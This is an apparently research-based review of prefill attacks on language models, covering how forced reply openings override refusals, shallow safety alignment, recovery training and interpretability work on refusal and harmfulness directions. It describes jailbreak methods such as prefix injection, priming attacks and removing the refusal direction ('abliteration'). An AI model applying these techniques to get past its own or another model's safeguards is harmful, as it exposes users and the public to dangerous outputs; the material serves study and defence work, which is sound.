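# Prefill attacks on language models: forcing a model to act against its preferences, and what its internal representations reveal

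## What a prefill is and how it can override a model's choices

A prefill is text that someone other than a language model writes at the start of the model's reply. The model then continues from that text as if it had written it. Software developers use prefills for routine tasks, such as making a reply begin in the right format. In a prefill attack, someone chooses the text so that the model produces something it would otherwise refuse or avoid, such as dangerous instructions or an argument for an option it normally turns down. The technique interests safety researchers partly because it is easy to use, requiring only a few words and no change to the request. It also lets them compare what a model writes with its internal activity, and the two do not always match.

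### Generation and chat templates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as

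$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the request, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ of the reply and $y_{<t}$ the reply so far. Multiplying these terms together, one per token, gives the probability of the whole reply.

Chat works the same way. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant, and the result is called a post-trained model. Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running such models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. The template turns a list of messages into that sequence, using control tokens to show where each message starts and whose it is. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, one control token opens a message, the name of the role follows (such as user or assistant), a second control token introduces the content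 and a third closes the message. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with the opening of an assistant message, and the model predicts the content. Without that opening, a model may continue the user's message instead.

To prefill a reply, the software writes the first words of the assistant's message and leaves off the closing marker, so the model continues that message. Hugging Face's library has a setting for this. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a prefill can go in either the reasoning or the answer. The model continues a prefill placed in the reasoning with more reasoning, whereas a prefill placed in the answer closes the reasoning block before the model generates anything.

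The model has no separate record of which assistant tokens it wrote. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chat models, computes its internal activity from the tokens in its context, so a word that somebody typed leaves it in the same state as the same word generated by the model. Mostly text carries over between turns, too. In the serving setup that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes, the program around the model resends the whole conversation every turn, and the server rebuilds the prompt from it instead of reusing the tokens the model generated.

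The role label marks a message as the model's own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as an assistant message, a user message and a system message (the slot for standing instructions), changing only the role label. They tested 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, giving users control over every token of the context. In 13 of them, the internal activity distinguished the assistant version from the other two, even when the model had not written the text. When the researchers edited the activity on a user's message to carry the assistant pattern, the edited models became more likely to claim the message as theirs, though by very different amounts.

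A reliable check on authorship therefore has to be done outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such a check for some accounts. Its interface returns an error if a customer has altered the messages that came before an earlier block of the model's reasoning.

### What fixing the first tokens does

In a prefill, the first $k$ draws never happen. The attacker supplies the tokens $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_k$, and the model's first free token comes from

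$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

A toy example with invented numbers shows why the result can change completely even though the request and the model are the same as before.

Suppose that a model receives a harmful request and assigns a probability of 0.99 to a first token that begins a refusal and 0.01 to one that begins a five-word agreeing phrase, which it then always finishes. After that phrase, it switches to a refusal only 5% of the time. Without a prefill, the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or roughly once in 105 attempts. If an attacker prefills the five words, the probability rises to 0.95. The prefill removes the factor of 0.01, which provided nearly all the protection, without changing either of the model's tendencies. If training had given the model a 90% chance of switching to a refusal after the agreeing phrase, the same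 prefill would succeed one time in ten.

According to Struppek and colleagues, real models resemble the first case more than the second, because safety training often makes them likely to refuse right after a harmful prompt. Once a response has opened by agreeing, a refusal would be an odd thing to write next.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) distinguishes a fixed prefill, a short opening such as an agreeing phrase, from a deep prefill of several sentences or part of an answer. It also numbers the tokens across the whole chat, which is useful for studying the model's internal activity. The assistant label comes before the first forced word, and these models process text from left to right, so nothing in the prefill can affect the activity at the label. A measurement there shows the response to the request alone, and later ones show how each forced word affects that response.

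### Ordinary uses, and the difference from a jailbreak

Most prefilling is harmless. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended starting the reply with a curly brace to get JSON, a structured data format, without an introduction. Groq, another provider, gives similar advice in *Assistant Message Prefilling*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists past uses that include resuming an interrupted reply and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Prefilling to avoid a refusal works the same way as an attack and differs only in whether the refusal was warranted. Starting with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic rejects requests that prefill the final assistant turn, although customers can still insert assistant messages earlier in the conversation. This restriction doesn't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

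Researchers prefill as well. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, mention safety evaluations that drop a model into a transcript of misbehaviour to see whether it carries on, interpretability experiments on reasoning, and test programs that replay one model's transcript through another. All of these put off-policy text, meaning text that the model did not generate itself, into the assistant's turns. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for an unrelated step, as Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*: processing the prompt once and storing the intermediate results to save time.)

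A jailbreak is any trick that gets a model past its safety training. In the familiar kind, the attacker changes the user's message by rewriting the request, wrapping it in role-play, or appending a string of characters found by an optimisation program. This changes $x$ in the notation above, but the model still draws its own first token. With a prefill, $x$ stays the same and the attacker writes the first tokens of the response. Those tokens also carry the assistant label instead of the user label. The user label marks text as external and possibly hostile, whereas *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the assistant label as amounting to "this is my own output, trust and continue". An attacker can use both methods together.

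### Refusals, preferences and beliefs

A prefill can target different kinds of model behavior, most often refusal. The model has been trained to decline certain requests, and the attack succeeds if it gives a harmful answer anyway.

A mild preference is much easier to override. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 picks indie games over blockbusters, and the experimenters then start its reply with praise for blockbusters. Either answer would be acceptable, so the prefill doesn't conflict with any safety rule. Anthropic's older guide gives a harmless example of the same technique, in which the user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The prefill says Claude doesn't have one, then chooses green and ends at "because", so the model has to supply the reasons.

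Beliefs about facts are different again, because they can be checked against an outside standard. For example, someone could ask a model whether the moon or the sun is bigger and prefill its reply with "The moon". Anyone can check what the model answers without the prefill. If the model goes on to defend the prefilled answer, that is weak evidence that its belief has changed, since a good text predictor should also be able to continue text by someone who is wrong.

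Confusing these cases leads to bad inferences. A model that stops halfway through a harmful prefill may be reacting to the harm, so stopping doesn't show that it noticed it hadn't written the opening. Wang and colleagues therefore built their test from low-stakes questions.

In these experiments, a preference is a choice that a model makes consistently when a question is asked in several wordings. It doesn't imply feeling. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 two-option questions, made seven paraphrases of each, forced the model to choose every time, and kept only the questions on which all seven answers agreed. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would pass this filter on one question in 64, or about 24 of the 1,527. A model that tends to pick the first option could pass far more often without preferring anything, unless the order of the options also varies. The experiments in *Multiple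 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore control for the order of the options and their labels as well as the wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that an indifferent model with no bias toward the first option should give each label half of the probability.

With enough pairwise choices, researchers can fit a utility to every option, such that the model picks option $i$ over option $j$ more often the further $u_i$ exceeds $u_j$. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that good work on a writing task, such as an essay or a translation, would bring about an outcome that the model had ranked high, or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome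 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, while work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. So a model can choose very consistently without those preferences motivating its work on other tasks. A prefill that reverses such a choice has reversed a stable disposition to answer in a certain way, and further evidence would be needed to show that the disposition is anything more.

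### Reading and changing the activity inside

At every token position, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are among the model's activations, and they contain much information that never reaches the output.

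A linear probe is a simple way to read a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many examples, labels each example for the property of interest, and fits a weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ that predicts the label from the activation $h$. Other methods need no labels. The Jacobian lens, for example, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on preferences. They had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks in random order, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Probes on a separate text-encoding model did worse,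 which suggests that a task's topic does not fully explain these correlations.

Gilg and colleagues used the same probe on prefilled replies. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a compliant reply into the assistant's turn for both. On Gemma, the probe scored the harmful replies 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, even though the words in the model's turn were fully cooperative. But when the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher. The score therefore depends on the role the model is told to play, and a low score does not simply reveal a fixed set of values.

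To find out what an activation causes, researchers have to change it. Steering does this by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction over the tokens of one task and subtracted it over the tokens of the other. As they moved from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, Gemma's rate of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice, though a large enough change may also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Patching reduces this concern because it copies in an activation that the model produced during another run. In the same study, patching showed that the token ending the user's message strongly affects the choice, mainly in the middle layers.

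Without an experiment of this kind, a successful probe shows only that information is present. If a probe detects harm halfway through a prefilled reply, the signal may be making refusal more likely, though not enough to cause it, or it may have no effect on the next word. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to give words random labels and see whether a probe can learn those too. If it can, it may only be memorising words. Another safeguard is to delete the direction that the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

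What a probe detects can differ greatly from what drives a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for truth into finer features and switched off groups of them. Switching off a group selected partly by how active its features were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

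## 2023 to 2024: the first prefill attacks and why refusal depended on the first few words

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) argued that a safety-trained model's objectives can conflict. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. In prefix injection, one of the paper's attacks, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeing phrase and then answer a harmful request. Asking for a particular opening is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in its pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer.

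Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to seven of them (22%) under prefix injection, two (6%) when the requested opening was just "Hello!", and one (3%) with no attack. This fits the explanation, but the sample is small. Claude v1.3 refused all 32.

Prefix injection is weaker than a prefill, since the model can still decline to write the phrase.

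### Forcing the opening directly

In December 2023, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues used prefills on open-weight models in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They compared two kinds of forced opening. The first was a sentence that agreed to the request and restated it. The second, which they called a priming attack, added the first few words of an actual answer and stopped mid-sentence, where it would be awkward for the model to switch to a refusal. A small base model with no safety training, given 15 examples, wrote each opening in about a second, while attacks that search for an effective string of characters could take one to two hours per prompt.

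On 485 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model almost never complied without an attack. By the researchers' own labelling, it produced harmful content 35% of the time after the agreeing sentence and 91% of the time after the priming attack. Vicuna, another chat model, already complied about 85% of the time after the agreeing sentence, and the priming attack's extra words barely raised that rate.

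The scores depend heavily on the judge. Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, gave the priming attack a 66% success rate on the same Llama-2 model, but it missed about a third of the replies that the human labeller had marked as harmful. Vega and colleagues suspected that the classifier gave too much weight to apologetic phrases. But a single author did the human labelling, and counted a reply as harmful even if the model backed out after giving some harmful content. Some of the answers counted as successful were also vague or wrong.

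Commercial models were exposed wherever the provider allowed prefilling, as Anthropic then did. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported a 100% attack success rate on Claude models from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, here as scored by GPT-4 on 50 requests. The figure of 100% combines a prefill with a long prompt template (a set of rules telling the model how to answer) and, for some models, up to 100 attempts per request. Their ablations separate these ingredients:

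| Model | Template, no prefill | Template and prefill | Prefill alone | Prefill alone, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 30% | 68% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 64% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 34% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 36% | 66% |

The first three columns give results for a single attempt. The prefill accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on Claude 3 Opus. On Claude 2.0, adding the prefill to the template did not increase success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied every time only when the attack used both the template and the prefill.

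Some of these successes are not real. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote a sentence agreeing to the request and then copied the template's five numbered steps without filling them in, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored such replies 10 out of 10. For Claude 3 Haiku with the prefill alone and ten attempts, the success rate was 98% when judged by GPT-4 but 32% when judged by a simpler rule-based method. The effect on the Claude 3 models is large under both judges when the attack includes the template, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

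Resistance to other jailbreaks did not protect models against prefilling. According to *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024), Llama-3.1 could refuse every request under two well-known prompt-based attacks and still be extremely vulnerable to prefilling.

### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. They called this shallow safety alignment, and most later work starts from this explanation. Their main evidence came from the base and post-trained chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and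 only a 5 counted as harmful.

Refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama-2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then reversed the prefill attack by starting the base models' answers with refusal phrases, to make models with no safety training refuse. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the same two openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%.

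A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, because people do so when they write. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only the opening words of a refusal. In the extreme case, training would make only the first token of a harmful answer impossible. If that token were already in place, the rest of the answer would be as likely as before training. The model would still pass every safety test in which it starts its own reply.

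To check whether real training takes this shortcut, they measured how far each chat model departs from its base model at every position. They first had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then fed both models the same answer and compared their predictions for token $k$, given the tokens before it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

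$$D_{\text{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented). At the first position, the probability of refusal is 0.99 for the chat model and 0.30 for the base model, and the divergence is about 1.14. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02, and the divergence is about 0.016, so the chat model's predictions are nearly back to the base model's.

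The measured curves had this shape in both model families, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Qi and colleagues traced this to the training data, because people who write example replies don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises replies the model generates, leaves a similar gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Late in a reply, the earlier words largely determine what comes next, so a small change to the model's parameters barely affects the prediction there. Training that starts from the base model therefore mostly changes predictions early in the reply, whatever the training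 objective.

If this account is right, a prefill of only a few tokens should work. Qi and colleagues prefilled the first few tokens of each harmful answer and let the chat model finish. Llama-2's attack success rate rose from near zero without a prefill to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, about where the divergence is concentrated. These runs used an empty system prompt, which generally makes attacks more successful.

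Refusal in a later model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, depended even more on the first few words. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fixed the opening of the model's replies to harmful requests. Replies were harmful 3.7% of the time when they opened with a refusal and 87% of the time when they didn't. In ordinary use, the model was safe because it opened about 91% of its replies to such requests with a refusal.

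### Training a model to recover

To give models practice at refusing after a harmful answer has begun, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions that did not overlap with their test sets. For each instruction $x$, they obtained a refusal $r$ from Llama-2's chat model and a harmful answer $h$ from a jailbroken copy of it. Each time an example came up in training, they set $k$ to 0 with probability one half and otherwise drew it uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100. They placed the first $k$ tokens of $h$ in the model's turn and trained the model to continue with $r$.

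The resulting text is incoherent. A numbered list of dangerous steps breaks off and a refusal starts, which is exactly the kind of example that no human annotator would write. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's own answers. The full objective was to minimise

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{1:k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

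where $x'$ and $y'$ are a harmless instruction and its answer. The first term penalises the model for giving the refusal a low probability after a harmful opening. The harmful tokens themselves are only context, and the model gets no credit for predicting them.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
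| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix on the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples at varied settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two attacks don't force any tokens. One searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start by agreeing, and the other samples replies under many settings and keeps the worst. Both work by getting past the opening refusal, so the drop in their success rates supports the idea that shallow refusal was a common weakness. But the optimised suffix still worked about half as often as before, which suggests that it does more than change the first words.

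After this training, the model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, as intended. It became only slightly less useful on ordinary tasks, with its win rate in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers had no access to Llama-2's original training data, so they could only add this training to the finished chat model, which they considered a poor substitute for including it from the start.

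Other groups got similar results. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), the same kind of training held the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama-2 to 0.8%. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that models trained without harmful openings tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew longer.

### Protecting the first tokens

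Shallow alignment is also easy to remove by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After six parameter updates, the model's rate of harmful answers without a prefill rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

They reasoned that if so much depends on those tokens, a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model could hold them in place. Their modified training objective multiplies the usual update at token $t$ by a weight

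$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model and $P_\theta$ the one in training. At the start the two are the same and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it originally was, the weight shrinks and learning at that position slows down. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how fast this happens. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for everything after that.

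Under this constraint, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% under the usual objective. The model could still learn ordinary tasks. It scored 50.1 on summarising dialogues, compared with 51.7 without the constraint, although it lost about four points of accuracy on school mathematics problems. Two control runs show why the constraint has to be uneven. The harmful-answer rate rose to 86.2% with a uniform $\beta_t$ of 0.1, while a uniform value of 2.0 kept the model safe but reduced its accuracy on the mathematics problems to 2.1%.

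The result also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, so that early steps didn't break the refusal before the constraint took effect. Without this gradual increase, the result was 29.1%.

The constraint only works when the provider controls fine-tuning, since anyone who has downloaded the parameters can choose a different objective. It also wasn't meant to stop prefills, because it preserves the refusal at the start of the reply without extending it to later tokens. Kazdan and colleagues later showed that fine-tuning can change what a model does after it has refused, which protecting the first tokens doesn't prevent.

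### How well the remedy lasts

Qi and colleagues trained their model on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on openings of up to 40. Their tests therefore don't show whether the model learned to stop giving harmful help at any point in a response, or only within the range it was trained on.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. They counted a refusal if the model produced a standard refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens. After a 500-token prefill, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore generalised to some extent well past 100 tokens, but the model still failed to refuse about half the time.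 Zhang and colleagues describe this as an arms race between the length of the attack and the depth of the training.

The training was also easy to undo by accident. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of harmless fine-tuning, but with plain requests and no prefill. After fine-tuning on dialogue summarisation, their recovery-trained Llama-2 answered 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original Llama-2 after the same fine-tuning. The most likely explanation for the two studies' different results is that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals partway through a response sooner than refusals at the start, though the studies also used different models and data.

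In early 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that prefills still worked on every major family of open-weight models they tested. Researchers have since tried other ways of extending safety training beyond the first few tokens. For reasoning models, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places misleading reasoning in half of the training examples. This reasoning leads towards compliance when the request is harmful and is overcautious when it is harmless, so the model has to learn to correct both errors. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages. Between token positions 20 and 100, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly on average as the standard method, and the models resisted prefills better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before it commits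 to an answer. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

### What the outputs could not settle

The evidence for shallow alignment, which consists of next-token probabilities and finished replies, shows that a few forced words can remove a refusal, but not why. The forced words might displace the model's assessment of the request, so that a few tokens into the answer nothing in the model's internal activity marks the request as harmful. Or the assessment might persist, and the model might continue anyway because the preceding words influence the next word more than the assessment does. Both explanations predict a small divergence late in the answer and a higher success rate for longer prefills.

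A prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change the model's activations on the request. It could instead weaken how strongly later positions represent the model's assessment of that request, or how much that representation affects the next word.

Recovery training weakly supports the second explanation. It seems unlikely that 256 examples taught Llama-2 what counts as harmful, so the information it needed was probably still available after a harmful opening. But the openings were also harmful text, and the model may have detected the harm in those words without keeping any assessment of the request. The training may also have built a connection that the original model lacked.

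*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) describes the work of this period as behavioural, showing that prefills succeed but not where inside the network refusal fails. Telling the two explanations apart requires reading the model's internal activity while it complies.

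## 2024 to 2025: models that recognise harm and comply anyway

To tell whether a model still recognises harm after a prefill, researchers need to measure that recognition separately from refusal. The best-known early measure combined recognition and refusal.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction, where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

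$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Features that vary at random within both groups mostly average out, so the result points along whatever distinguishes the groups. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

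To remove the direction from an activation, they subtracted the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. With only two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). They did this at every layer and position. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and without the direction they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer had the opposite effect, and models refused harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

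Anyone who has a model's parameters can make the removal permanent by editing them, which costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. People share the edited models under the name "abliterated". The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The edit hardly changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

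*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several refusal directions that work independently of each other, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, making models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

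A bigger problem for the question about prefills is that it is unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted the harmless ones, so subtracting the averages cannot separate recognising harm from preparing to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might stand for harm or danger. In a small Qwen model, they also found that an optimised jailbreak suffix reduced activity along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The model may have stopped recognising the harm, or it may have recognised it without preparing to refuse.

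### Harmful content behind a safe answer

Conversely, a model can give a safe answer while its internal activity contains harmful content. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Who's asking?* by decoding from early layers. They took the activation from an earlier layer at the end of the prompt, passed it straight to the final layer, and used the result to produce the first token of the reply.

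Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tried this on harmful requests that the models had refused, 169 for Llama 2 13B and 157 for Vicuna 13B, decoding from each of the first five layers. Human raters found more harmful answers than in the original replies, especially from Vicuna, but also more answers too garbled to be informative. In the published version, they used 100 requests that another model had reworded to sound less obviously harmful. Llama 2 responded to 39% of them with normal decoding and to 56% when decoding started from layers after the 13th.

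These rates overstate how much harmful information the model produced. A reply counted as a response even if it only showed willingness to answer. The combined rates also count a request as answered if decoding from any of the layers worked, so early decoding had several attempts at each request, compared with one for the normal model. The raters agreed only moderately with each other.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that safety training adds safeguards in particular layers and leaves harmful information in the earlier ones. But their method changes only the first generated token. If the early layers produce an opening word other than a refusal, the model may continue from it as it would from a prefill, and write the harmful content using all its layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusal forms in the later layers than that a harmful answer already exists in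 the early ones.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the signals for harm and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Models refuse much less often if the template tokens after the user's request are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

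Zhao and colleagues studied chat models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. At both the end of the request and the end of the prompt, they located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, both were closer to the cluster that matched whether the model was about to refuse or accept.

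They then took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along either one still made models refuse harmless requests, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a low similarity does not prove that two directions work independently. Testing whether the two differ in function requires a situation in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words.

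Zhao and colleagues created one by adding a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their slides give the expected answers:

| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly | |
| Subtract the harmfulness direction | | No |
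| Add the refusal direction | No | No |

The harmful column is more informative about the refusal direction, because on harmless requests the model already answers "No" and the direction has nothing to change. If the refusal direction made a harmful request seem more harmful, the model would be even more likely to answer "Certainly", but it switches to "No". The harmfulness direction makes the model say "Certainly" in this test and refuse in ordinary use, so it cannot simply be promoting refusal words.

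The test is weaker evidence about refusal itself, because answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers confirmed that "refusal rate" in this test meant the rate of "No" answers, and said that the refusal direction might work in a shallow way, by making such words more likely. That would fit shallow alignment, since a signal that mainly promotes opening words would have little effect once an attacker has written the start of the response.

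Under jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of attack. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal therefore caught many harmful requests that the model had not refused. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

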